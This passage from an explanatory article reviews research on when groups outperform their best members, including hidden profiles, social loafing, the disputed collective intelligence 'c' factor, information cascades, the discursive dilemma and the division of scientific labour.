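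| Basis of the prediction | Error, against the best member | Error, against a random member |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first 15 tasks | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |
| McGrath's types as categories | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Ratings on McGrath's features | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ratings on all 24 features | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Predictions based on McGrath's categories were no more accurate than predictions that ignored the task. Using the 24 features instead reduced the squared error by about 43% on both standards. The remaining error is still large enough that when the model predicts a tie with the best individual, the group could easily do a quarter better or worse. The test also covered only five new tasks, so the accuracy might be quite different for another five.

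The researchers measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values and checking how much worse the predictions became. The most important feature was whether the task has a demonstrably correct answer, followed by how creative the task is. Groups did better on tasks that scored high on either feature, and on tasks that members could divide. They did worse on tasks where people can't be sure whether a solution will work. These are correlations, because the researchers could choose tasks but couldn't vary one feature of a task while holding the rest fixed.

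The finding on creative tasks can be consistent with decades of brainstorming research, in which groups that talk produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, because the standards are different. Brainstorming studies pool the separate workers' ideas and remove duplicates, while Hu and colleagues compared the group with the best individual. Their groups thought of 1.6 times as many ways to categorise food as that person did. If the members' ideas did not overlap, a group of three would need a ratio closer to 3 to match what they produce separately.

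### Answers that members can demonstrate

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis listed the conditions under which a group can recognise a correct answer. The members need a shared system of rules for judging answers and enough information to find the correct one. The member who has the answer needs the ability, time and motivation to show that it is right, and the others need to know enough to follow the explanation. Several of the 24 features in *The Task Space* come from this list.

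Laughlin's letters-to-numbers problems meet these conditions unusually well. Each of the letters A to J stands for a different digit, and the solver has to find out which. On each trial the solver proposes a sum such as A + B and gets the result in letters, say DG. The solver then guesses the code and learns whether the guess is right. If A + B = DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits can't add to more than 17. Any group member can check this argument, even one who wouldn't have thought of it.

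In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin and colleagues compared groups of two to five people with the best of an equal number of individuals. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best individual, a result called strong synergy. They also proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more in one trial. For example, the ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9, so adding them all gives 45, and the two letters in the answer must stand for 4 and 5.

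Pairs needed more trials than larger groups, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The British Psychological Society's account of the study calls three the optimum size for logic problems, though the researchers left open whether this holds for other tasks. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals at decoding letters into digits.

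Groups do less well if the evidence can refute a wrong answer but can't prove the right one. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), groups of four and sets of four individuals working alone tried to work out a hidden rule from examples. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting hypotheses that the evidence ruled out, but only matched the second-best at finding the correct rule. A likely reason is that one counterexample is enough to reject a rule, while several rules may fit all the examples seen so far.

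The same distinction helps explain why groups beat the best individual at Word Construction but not at Advertisement Writing, although *The Task Space* rates both as creative. A player can instantly see whether a string of letters is an English word, so members can pool their words. Nobody can demonstrate that an advertisement will work, and the groups got caught up in discussing it.

When nobody can prove an answer, a group can do well by identifying its best member. In a study by Meslec (2014), *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Some groups learned to identify their best member through an analogy rather than a direct instruction. These groups outscored their best member by about 3 points on average, while groups in two comparison conditions fell short of theirs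 by about 1.4 and 2.5 points.

Results varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of 9 to 10 points, so many groups did not follow the average pattern. The groups were also making a second attempt at a task every member had already thought about. This practice could account for some of the 3 points but not for the difference between conditions, because all the groups had it.

### Hidden profiles

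Sometimes a group has all the facts it needs to find the right answer, but no member can find it alone. This happens in a task called a hidden profile, where the facts that point to the right answer are split among the members, while the facts they all share point to a wrong one.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have to hire either Kim or Lee, and the better candidate is the one with more strengths. Kim has four strengths and Lee has three. All three members know all of Lee's strengths and one of Kim's, but each of Kim's other three strengths is known to only one member.

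| | Strengths of Kim they know | Strengths of Lee they know | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1st and 2nd | all three | Lee, 3 to 2 |
| Ben | 1st and 3rd | all three | Lee, 3 to 2 |
| Carla | 1st and 4th | all three | Lee, 3 to 2 |
| All facts together | all four | all three | Kim, 4 to 3 |

Everyone prefers Lee, so the best member is wrong, a majority vote is wrong, and the at-least-one score is zero. The three could still choose correctly by pooling their facts. Hidden profiles are therefore one of the clearest opportunities for a group to achieve what no combination of its members' separate answers could.

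In practice, groups often miss the opportunity. One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. Suppose each member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A fact that all three know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, while a fact that only one person knows comes up 40% of the time. The probability that all three of Kim's lesser-known strengths come up is 0.4³, or about 6%.

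The three members will agree on Kim only if each mentions the strength that only they know about. If only Ann and Ben do, Carla counts four strengths for Kim and three for Lee, but Ann and Ben each see a tie. Since all three preferred Lee from the start, they may see no reason to keep talking.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this design in 1985 in an experiment where groups of students chose among candidates for student president. Groups with a hidden profile chose the best candidate much less often than groups whose members all had the full set of facts, and discussion tended to reinforce the preferences that members brought with them. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu and colleagues found the same pattern across the next 25 years of experiments, which makes this one of the better-supported failures of group discussion. Researchers have since also given hidden profiles to AI agents.

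These failures can happen even when every member reasons well. Ann, Ben and Carla each draw the right conclusion from what they know, but an observer who sees only the decision to hire Lee might think that all three are poor judges of candidates.

### Coordination and effort

Groups also lose output on physical tasks, where there is little to discuss. In the late nineteenth century, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann found that the average force each person exerts on a rope falls as more people pull together. This compares the group's pull with the sum of what its members can pull alone. The shortfall could come from poorer coordination, less effort or both.

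In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) first repeated Ringelmann's experiment with groups of one to six people. Average performance fell as a second and third person joined, but adding a fourth, fifth or sixth made little further difference. Ringelmann, by contrast, had found a steady decline.

They then separated the two explanations with sham groups, in which one real participant pulled alongside accomplices who only pretended to. The participant had nobody to coordinate with, so any drop had to come from reduced effort. Participants still pulled less hard when they believed that one or two others were helping, so poor coordination can't be the whole explanation. Larger sham groups again made little further difference.

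Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, an entry in a collection of teaching resources, attributes it to people's belief that their contribution is less noticeable or less necessary in a group. In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined the studies published until then and found loafing across many kinds of task. They proposed that people work harder in a group the more they expect their own effort to lead to a result they value.

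Later evidence suggests that loafing is not inevitable. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, combined 622 comparisons between the effort people make alone and in a team, and found no overall effect. Whether people tried harder or less hard in a team depended on whether the team could do without their contribution, whether they could compare themselves with the others, and whether anyone could evaluate their individual work.

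A rope-pulling team does not meet these conditions well, because nobody can see who is slacking. But in a swimming relay, each swimmer is indispensable and everyone can see how fast they swim. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues examined 302,576 performances in individual and relay races as part of a set of studies that found extra effort in teams (*On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*).

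People do not reliably report their own loafing. Torka and colleagues found that participants who worked harder in a team said so, but those who worked less hard did not report any drop in effort. A team may therefore be losing effort even if all its members sincerely say they are doing their best.

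## Does a group have a general ability of its own?

The experiment on 20 tasks compared groups with individuals, which doesn't show whether some groups are consistently better than others. Even if groups in general do badly at Whac-a-Mole and well at Word Construction, the same few groups may do best at both. A group's results on a few tasks would then help predict its result on the next one, much as an IQ test helps predict a person's school grades. The c factor, the proposed group counterpart of g, is meant to measure this consistency.

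Researchers disagree about whether group scores on different tasks correlate strongly enough to justify a single factor. They also disagree about whether such a factor belongs to the group or only reflects the intelligence of its members.

### The 2010 experiments

Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each member first took an intelligence test alone. The group then did five tasks, chosen to cover all four of McGrath's broad types: generating, choosing, negotiating and executing. Finally, the group played checkers against a computer, so the researchers could test whether the earlier results predicted how well it played.

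Slides from Northwestern University (2013) describe some of the tasks. In the negotiation task, members planned a shopping trip in a shared car. Each wanted to buy as many of their own items as possible at the best places, and the group's score was the sum of its members' scores. In the typing task, members had limited time to type a difficult text into a shared online document, and they lost points for errors and skipped words.

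Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. All ten correlations between pairs of tasks were positive, ranging from 0.12 to 0.50, with an average of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the second for 18%. If all ten correlations had been exactly 0.28, the first factor would have accounted for 42%. If the five tasks had been unrelated, it would have accounted for 20% in a very large sample and somewhat more among 40 groups, because some tasks would correlate by chance. Woolley and colleagues calculated that a factor had to account for about 28% to stand out from chance.

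A group's c score is a weighted total of its results on the five tasks, and some tasks are much more closely related to it than others:

| Task | Correlation with c | Share of the task's variation that c accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral judgement | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

The first factor's 43% is the average of the last column.

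The c score correlated at 0.52 with the result at checkers. No single task predicted that result as well, though typing came close at 0.44. With only 40 groups, the 0.52 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.72.

Members' own intelligence predicted much less. Members' average test score correlated at 0.19 with c and 0.18 with the checkers result, and the best member's score correlated at 0.27 and 0.13. None of the four correlations was statistically significant.

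The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and a different intelligence test. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variation and the second for 20%. Some of these groups did ten tasks instead of five, with similar results. The final task was an architectural design problem, which 63 other people did alone. Intelligence correlated at 0.33 with the result among those individuals. Among groups, members' average intelligence correlated at 0.18 with the result, which was not significant. The c score predicted the groups' designs even after the researchers controlled for members' intelligence, which itself added almost nothing to the prediction from c.

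Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the intelligence of the most intelligent member. These correlations were statistically significant but correspond to only 2% and 4% of the variation in c. Woolley and colleagues concluded that c is a property of the group itself and not just of the people in it.

### Support from 22 studies

Members of the same research team later combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). They again found a general factor, which also predicted results on tasks outside the test. According to *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), the average correlation between tasks in the pooled data was 0.27, and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variation. Both figures are almost the same as in 2010.

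The larger sample makes it unlikely that the 2010 result was a fluke. But Rowe and colleagues point out that the 22 studies all came from the team's own research with one set of online tests. About half were unpublished, and the analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

The eight main tasks in this set are typing text, typing numbers, brainstorming words, brainstorming uses for an object, unscrambling words, solving visual puzzles, solving sudoku and memorising pictures. Two involve typing and two involve brainstorming, so some of the correlations may reflect narrow skills, such as fast typing, rather than a general ability.

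Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, used the same data to ask what c consists of. The best-fitting model had three parts (collective memory, attention and reasoning) with the general factor above them, as in the hierarchical view of g. The model did especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. The analysis refines the theory of c but adds no independent evidence for it, since the data are the same.

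### Social perceptiveness, turn-taking and the share of women

If members' intelligence hardly predicts c, other features of the group might. Woolley and colleagues found that group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c, but three other variables did.

Three features of a group correlated with its c. The first was social perceptiveness, which the researchers called social sensitivity. They measured it with Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people see only the eye region of a face and judge what the person is thinking or feeling. A group's average score correlated with c at 0.26. The second was how evenly members shared the speaking turns. Among groups that wore badges recording who spoke, those with more uneven turn-taking tended to have a lower c (a correlation of −0.41). The third was the share of women in the group, which had a correlation of 0.23 with c.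 Women did better than men on the eyes test, which largely accounted for this correlation. When the researchers analysed all three variables together, only social perceptiveness remained statistically significant.

The 2010 data do not establish that social perceptiveness matters more than intelligence, although the two are often contrasted. The correlation for average intelligence was 0.15, and with 192 groups its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.28, which includes the 0.26 found for social perceptiveness.

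The causes are also uncertain. Random assignment rules out the possibility that perceptive people chose to join better groups, but they may have other traits that help a group. Nobody assigned the speaking turns, so an even conversation may be a result of the group's ability as well as a cause of it. For example, if only one of three people understands a puzzle, that person will probably do most of the talking.

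Riedl and colleagues again found that the share of women in a group predicted c through social perceptiveness. In their comparison of predictors, measures of how the group collaborated were about twice as important as members' individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). Social perceptiveness, age diversity and group size also helped predict c.

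"Twice as important" here refers to predicting a group's score. Measures of collaboration describe what the group did while it worked, so one would expect them to track its score more closely than tests of its members' individual ability. Collaboration and individual ability are also not fully separate, because skilled members may find it easier to divide the work or recognise a good suggestion.

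Rowe and colleagues tested the three original predictors on 85 Australian university students in 29 groups, and none was significant. The correlation with the group's total score was 0.27 for social perceptiveness, 0.19 for unevenness in speaking turns and −0.17 for the share of women. The correlation for social perceptiveness is practically the same as in 2010, but with 29 groups it would have had to reach about 0.37 to be significant. The turn-taking result is harder to reconcile with the earlier one, because its 95% interval, about −0.19 to 0.52, excludes the −0.41 found in 2010.

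### Is one factor enough?

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined six published samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. They argued that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. In the 2010 figures, for example, it accounts for 14% of the variation on brainstorming and 18% on moral judgement, less than the 20% it would average across five unrelated tasks.

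They also suspected that two statistical artefacts had inflated the correlations. One is low effort. Suppose performance on different tasks is unrelated among groups that try, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores two standard deviations lower on everything. This adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36 to the variance of every task and to the covariance of every pair. If the variance is 1 within both kinds of group, any two tasks would have a correlation of 0.36/1.36, or 0.26. A few uninterested groups could therefore produce correlations as large as those in the 22 studies.

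The other artefact arises because groups are made up of individuals. A group's results depend partly on its members' abilities, and those abilities correlate across tasks for reasons that have nothing to do with the group.

In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that their critics had misinterpreted how strongly the factor was related to the tasks. They also argued that the data did not support the claim that members' effort and ability had inflated the correlations, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

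Research on individuals gives some support to the first part of the reply. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, calculated that c accounts for about 30% of the variation on an average task, counting only what the tasks have in common. Some statisticians recommend at least 50%. But g also accounted for only 30% in a sample of 85 people who took a short, established intelligence test, so applying this rule strictly would count against both factors.

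In 2010, Woolley and her co-authors found that motivation did not predict c, but this is only weak evidence that c does not reflect effort. Torka and colleagues found that people who make less effort in a team tend not to report it. Whether effort should count depends on the purpose of the measurement. An employer who wants to know which team will get the work done cares about both effort and ability, while a researcher who wants to measure ability has to separate the two.

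#### Groups that communicate by text

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no common factor in groups that worked by text chat. They describe the experiment in LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017). The four tasks were brainstorming, choosing between alternatives, negotiating, and a more complex task that combined all three. When 91 people did the tasks alone, a single factor emerged, and it correlated at 0.32 with a standard intelligence test. But when 86 groups of three to five people did them over Gmail chat, the average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no combination of three or more tasks produced a single factor. Groups of more intelligent people did no better than others.

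Barlow and Dennis concluded that c may only reflect skill at working face to face. But Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that the eyes test predicted collective intelligence equally well online and face to face, and the 22-study analysis found few differences between the two settings. The choice of tasks is another possible explanation. *g versus c* notes that there is little evidence that these tasks reliably measure intelligence. However, the tasks produced a factor when individuals worked alone, so poor tasks can't be the whole explanation either.

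#### Differences between kinds of task

A first attempt to pool findings from several research teams also produced evidence against a single factor. Graf, Gimpel and Barlow (2019), in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, combined 13 studies of 745 teams, including both studies from 2010. They sorted the tasks into five types, and the estimated correlations between types averaged 0.001. The first factor accounted for 17% of the variation and the second for 15%. Three factors fitted the data best, and the researchers identified them as creativity, conflict resolution and task execution.

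The average of 0.001 is surprising because *g versus c* covers many of the same studies and counts 163 positive correlations out of 171. Part of the difference may be that Graf and colleagues estimated only correlations between different types of task, leaving out those between, say, two kinds of logic puzzle. They also adjusted for whether teams met in person or online. Their result therefore depends on several modelling choices and does not show that the original correlations were zero.

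Rowe and colleagues report that a later analysis by Graf-Drasch and colleagues found that a single factor did hold for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning. Ill-structured tasks, which involve planning, creativity or conflicting motives, required several factors. The original 2010 data fit this division fairly well. Visual puzzles and typing, which have clear standards for a good result, correlated most strongly with c, and brainstorming and moral judgement correlated most weakly.

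Rowe and colleagues proposed another structure for group ability, based on 29 groups. They borrowed a distinction from research on individuals between fluid intelligence, used for unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge. Their groups did two vocabulary tests, a set of visual puzzles, a brainstorming task and a memory test about a short film. A model with one factor for vocabulary and another for the remaining tasks fitted better than a single-factor model, but neither fitted well. On a common index of fit, where values above 0.90 count as good, the two-factor model scored 0.83 and the single-factor model 0.69. A sample of 29 groups is also too small for firm conclusions about which model is right.

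The analyses by Kommol, Graf and Rowe and their colleagues each divide collective intelligence differently, partly because factor analysis can only find patterns among the tasks that researchers include. For example, a set of tests without vocabulary questions can't produce a vocabulary factor.

### Could c be the members' own intelligence?

Even a strong common factor would not show that groups have an ability of their own. A researcher could sort people into random sets of n and give each set the average of its members' separate scores. Averaging divides the covariance between any two tests by n and the standard deviation of each test by √n. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the n cancels and the sets' average scores correlate exactly as individual scores do. These nominal groups would have the same first factor as individuals, even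 though their members had never done anything together.

The case for a separate group ability therefore depends less on the 43% than on the weak correlation between c and members' intelligence. Other studies have found a much stronger correlation. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Bates and Gupta reported three studies with 106 groups in total. According to *g versus c*, their first factor accounted for up to 50% of the variation, more than in any other study in the review. Bates and Gupta therefore agreed that group scores have something in common. But members' average IQ explained over 80% of the differences in group scores, compared with about 2% in the 2010 study, and they concluded that the factor was simply the members' intelligence.

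One possible reason for the disagreement is the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta used tasks close to those in ordinary intelligence tests, such as visual puzzles and finding missing letters. In Rowe and colleagues' study of 29 groups, members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on visual puzzles but only 0.24 with its total score on all five tasks. Individual ability may carry over to the group more easily when one member can show the others why an answer is right, as is often possible with such puzzles.

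However, the first study in 2010 also used visual puzzles for both individuals and groups, and the correlation was 0.19, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the gap between 0.19 and 0.69. The gap is also larger than chance would usually produce in samples of 40 and 29 groups.

Barlow and Dennis's result fits neither side. They found a factor among individuals that disappeared in groups. If a group's score were just the average of what its members could do alone, the factor should have survived. Its disappearance suggests that working together by chat disrupted whatever individual ability would have contributed, though different people were tested alone and in groups.

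#### How a study can miss the effect of members' ability

A study can find a weak correlation between members' intelligence and group performance even when intelligence matters. If the members all have similar ability, their ability can't explain much of the difference between groups. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of which professional basketball players score most, because nearly all of them are tall.

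Random assignment reduces how much groups differ in average ability, because clever and less clever members tend to balance out within each group. If individual IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of 15/√3, or about 8.7 points.

Let r be the correlation between average ability and group performance when group averages vary as much as individual scores do. If the averages vary only u times as much, and all other influences on performance stay the same, the correlation becomes

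r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

Unreliable tests reduce the correlation further. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that doesn't come from random error. Researchers can expect to observe a correlation of r′ multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The table starts from a correlation of 0.5 and adds one complication at a time.

| Situation | Expected correlation |
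|---|---|
| Group averages vary as much as individual scores | 0.50 |
| Random groups of three | 0.32 |
| The same, but members are students with two thirds of the usual spread in ability | 0.22 |
| The same, but the tests of members and groups have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.15 |

The final figure equals the correlation between average intelligence and c in 2010. Because the inputs are invented, the match isn't evidence that the true correlation was 0.5, but a substantial effect could still produce an observed correlation of 0.15.

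The architectural design task allows a more direct check. Intelligence correlated at 0.33 with the results of people who worked alone. The groups in that study had 3.8 members on average, so u is about 0.51, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.18 for groups, which is what Woolley and colleagues found. If the formula's assumptions hold, random assignment alone would explain the apparent drop in the importance of intelligence.

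This argument is limited because the eyes test is also imperfect, and random assignment narrows the spread of its group averages too. These problems can explain why the correlation with intelligence was small, but they explain why it was smaller than the correlation with social perceptiveness only if they affected the intelligence scores more than the eyes test scores.

The comparison between intelligence and c is less even. Researchers measure c from the group's own work, so random assignment doesn't average it across members. The c score and the final task also come from the same people in the same session, so a tired or bored group is likely to do badly on both. *g versus c* adds that an average IQ gives equal weight to every member, including those who hardly take part. If one person does most of the work throughout the session, both c and the final result will mainly reflect that person's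 ability, while the average IQ will not.

Other common causes are possible. The same review describes how LePine and colleagues (2008) analysed 138 studies and found a general factor in the quality of teamwork, which correlated at 0.27 with team performance. So a group might do well on many tasks because its members are able, coordinate well or try hard, or because one of them takes over. Each of these could produce a first factor of about the same size.

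### Predicting results outside the test

A measure can be useful even if its cause is unclear. *g versus c* therefore compares how well c and members' average IQ predict a group's performance on separate tasks. It covers 19 samples with 1,359 groups, but only some of them allowed this comparison. The table adds an average from three older meta-analyses of members' IQ.

| Predictor | Correlation with group performance | 95% interval | Evidence |
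|---|---|---|---|
| c factor | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 8 samples, 857 groups |
| Members' average IQ, in research on c | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 | 5 samples, 366 groups |
| Members' average IQ, in older research | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 3 meta-analyses |

In research on c, the factor predicts group performance better than IQ does, but no better than IQ did in the much more extensive older research. The older meta-analyses included teams outside the laboratory, which may differ more in average ability than random groups do because some employers hire more selectively than others. This could explain why IQ was a better predictor in the older research.

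The 0.26 is also half the 0.52 that Woolley and colleagues first found for checkers, and the results varied widely between studies. All but one of the samples used to calculate the 0.26 came from Woolley and her collaborators.

Of the 19 samples in the review, 7 came from independent researchers. Woolley and her collaborators succeeded every time they tried to reproduce the c factor, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Among the independent researchers, Barlow and Dennis found no common factor, whereas Bates and Gupta found a strong one but disputed its cause. No one repeated the 2010 studies exactly, so differences in tasks and procedures may explain some of the disagreement.

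Most of the samples were also too small. A study needs about 84 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 782 groups for a correlation of 0.1. Only about a fifth were large enough to reliably detect a correlation of the size the review found, so a non-significant result from one of the others, whether for c or for IQ, is weak evidence that there is no effect. *g versus c* advises organisations and schools to keep using individual IQ tests until there is better evidence for c.

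The more recent study by Rowe and colleagues has the same weakness. After the main tests, their 29 groups imagined they were stranded on the moon and ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival. The groups' total scores on the earlier tests correlated only 0.11 with their results on the moon task. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.46, so the data are consistent with both no relation and the 0.26 in the table.

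Rowe and colleagues also asked the students for their most recent marks on university group assignments, and 30 provided them. The marks correlated at 0.47 with the total score of the student's group in the experiment and at 0.40 with the student's own IQ. The group test may therefore predict performance in real life, but if it does, it must partly measure something about the individual members, because the students had presumably done most of these assignments with people other than their partners in the experiment. This evidence is only suggestive, since the sample was small and students may have been more willing to share good marks than bad ones.

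Rowe and colleagues propose giving individuals and groups parallel versions of the same established intelligence tests. This would show whether c predicts anything that members' scores on the same kind of test do not. The study would need at least 84 groups to reliably detect a correlation of 0.3, almost three times as many as they had.

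## Can a group reason well when its members do not, or badly when they do?

Correlations can show how often able people form able groups, but not whether good reasoning by the members ever guarantees good reasoning by the group. Philosophers and economists have studied that question mainly with proofs and computer simulations. They have found situations where sensible people reach a bad result as a group, and others where a group does well because its members are stubborn or want credit for themselves. It is much less clear how often real groups are in such situations.

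### The independence thesis

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) give that name to the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. If this is true, we can't infer how a scientific community should work just from how individual scientists should reason, or vice versa.

In one model, scientists repeatedly choose among the same options, such as several treatments for a disease. Each option has a fixed but unknown average payoff. After every round, scientists see their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with. A method is a rule for choosing the next option from the results seen so far. It works alone if an isolated scientist who follows it has a probability of choosing the best option that approaches 1 over time. It works in a group if that probability approaches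 1 for every member.

A scientist who always chooses the option with the best record may never retry a good treatment that failed its first few patients. One remedy is to pick at random with probability 1/n in round n and otherwise choose the option with the best record. The expected number of random picks, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the scientist keeps returning to every option, but less and less often.

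Suppose that scientists experiment less when they can see more of other people's results, which seems reasonable. On their nth pick, they choose at random with probability 1/nᵏ, where k is the number of people whose results they see, including themselves. For an isolated scientist k is 1, and the method works. If three scientists share all their results, each can expect to make 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … random picks, which never adds up to more than about 1.2, however long they work. All three may settle permanently on a poor treatment, although each would have found the best one alone.

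A group can also reason well when no member's method works alone. Suppose each scientist has a favourite option, chooses it with probability 1/n, and otherwise chooses the option with the best record. A scientist working alone this way can get stuck on a poor favourite. But if every option is somebody's favourite, the community never stops testing any of them. Colleagues see the best option succeed and adopt it, then their own colleagues do the same, until the whole community has found it.

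Good individual reasoning can guarantee good group reasoning if the individual standard is demanding enough. Mayo-Wilson and his co-authors consider methods that succeed whatever the other people in the community do, and prove that a group of scientists who all use such methods will succeed too. But a group of scientists with favourites can meet the corresponding group standard even when none of them meets the individual one.

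These results describe what happens given unlimited time, so a community could meet the standard and still take a million years to find the best treatment. The scientists with favourite treatments are also fairly sensible, since they switch when the evidence favours another. The proofs show that individual success and group success can each occur without the other, but not how often this happens in real laboratories.

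### When sensible people copy one another

A queue of people can reach the wrong answer without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws one marble, which has a 60% chance of matching the majority colour, and puts it back. They hear the guesses of everyone ahead of them, then announce which colour they think is more common.

The first person announces the colour they drew, and so does the second, even if the colours differ. If both say red, a third person who draws blue has two pieces of evidence for red and one for blue, so they should say red. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their announcements add no new information. Economists call this an information cascade.

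The first two people are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start afresh. A long queue therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. A majority vote by 101 people who each relied on their own marble would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But a person late in the queue still does better by following the others, which is right 69% of the time, than by trusting one marble, which is right 60% of the time.

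Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews experiments with real queues, which largely confirm that groups waste information in this way. Some participants trusted their own draw when they should have followed the others. This lowered their chance of being right but gave the people behind them new evidence.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about real-world examples of rational groups with irrational members, and argue that cascades are better analysed as a problem of cooperation. Someone who knowingly gives up a little accuracy to inform others is not reasoning badly, so the group may not be benefiting from its members' irrationality. The experiments haven't established whether participants had that motive.

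### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Cascades arise because people influence one another. A group can also contradict itself when its members vote separately and all reason correctly.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires payment if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
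|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on linked questions like these while meeting three conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual judgements, give every member equal weight, and apply the same rule to each question, using only the members' answers to that question. A group must therefore give up completeness, consistency or one of the three conditions, although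 each seems reasonable.

The court could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. The defendant would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think the defendant should not. With three premises, the court could even reach a conclusion that every judge rejects, because if each judge rejects a different premise, every premise still passes by two votes to one. The procedure also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge 2 could keep the defendant from having to pay by voting that there was no contract, despite believing that there was.

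Alternatively, the court could vote only on the conclusion. The defendant would not have to pay, but the court would have no agreed reason for its decision, and later courts would not know whether the contract was invalid or had not been broken.

Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for every judgement also prevents this contradiction. If more than two thirds accept each premise and more than two thirds reject the conclusion, fewer than a third are missing from each of the three majorities, so at least one person must belong to all three. That person would hold contradictory views, which is impossible if every member is consistent. However, a group using this rule often reaches no judgement. With three judges, the rule requires unanimity, and the judges in the table are not unanimous on any question, so they would reach no judgement.

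The problem also does not arise if members' views follow a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proved that majority voting is consistent if members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. If Judge 3 had answered no to everything, the order 1, 2, 3 would work and the court would adopt Judge 2's views. No order works for the original answers. Each judge is alone on one question, Judges 2 and 3 in rejecting a premise and Judge 1 in accepting the conclusion, so all three would have to stand at an end.

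The dilemma is therefore possible, but not a constant danger. Still, a contradiction between a committee's decision and its stated reasons doesn't by itself show that any member is confused.

### Dividing scientific work

In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community may do better if its members pursue different approaches, including some that look less promising. If everyone picks the approach most likely to work, nobody is exploring the alternatives when it fails.

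In an invented example, ten scientists can each use method A or method B to find the structure of a molecule. If n scientists use a method, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for A and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for B. Each extra scientist on a method helps less than the previous one, and the two methods succeed or fail independently.

| How the scientists choose | Using A | Using B | Chance that at least one method works |
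|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the method more likely to work | 10 | 0 | 60% |
| Each seeks the largest expected share of credit | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| They maximise the community's chance | 6 | 4 | 71% |

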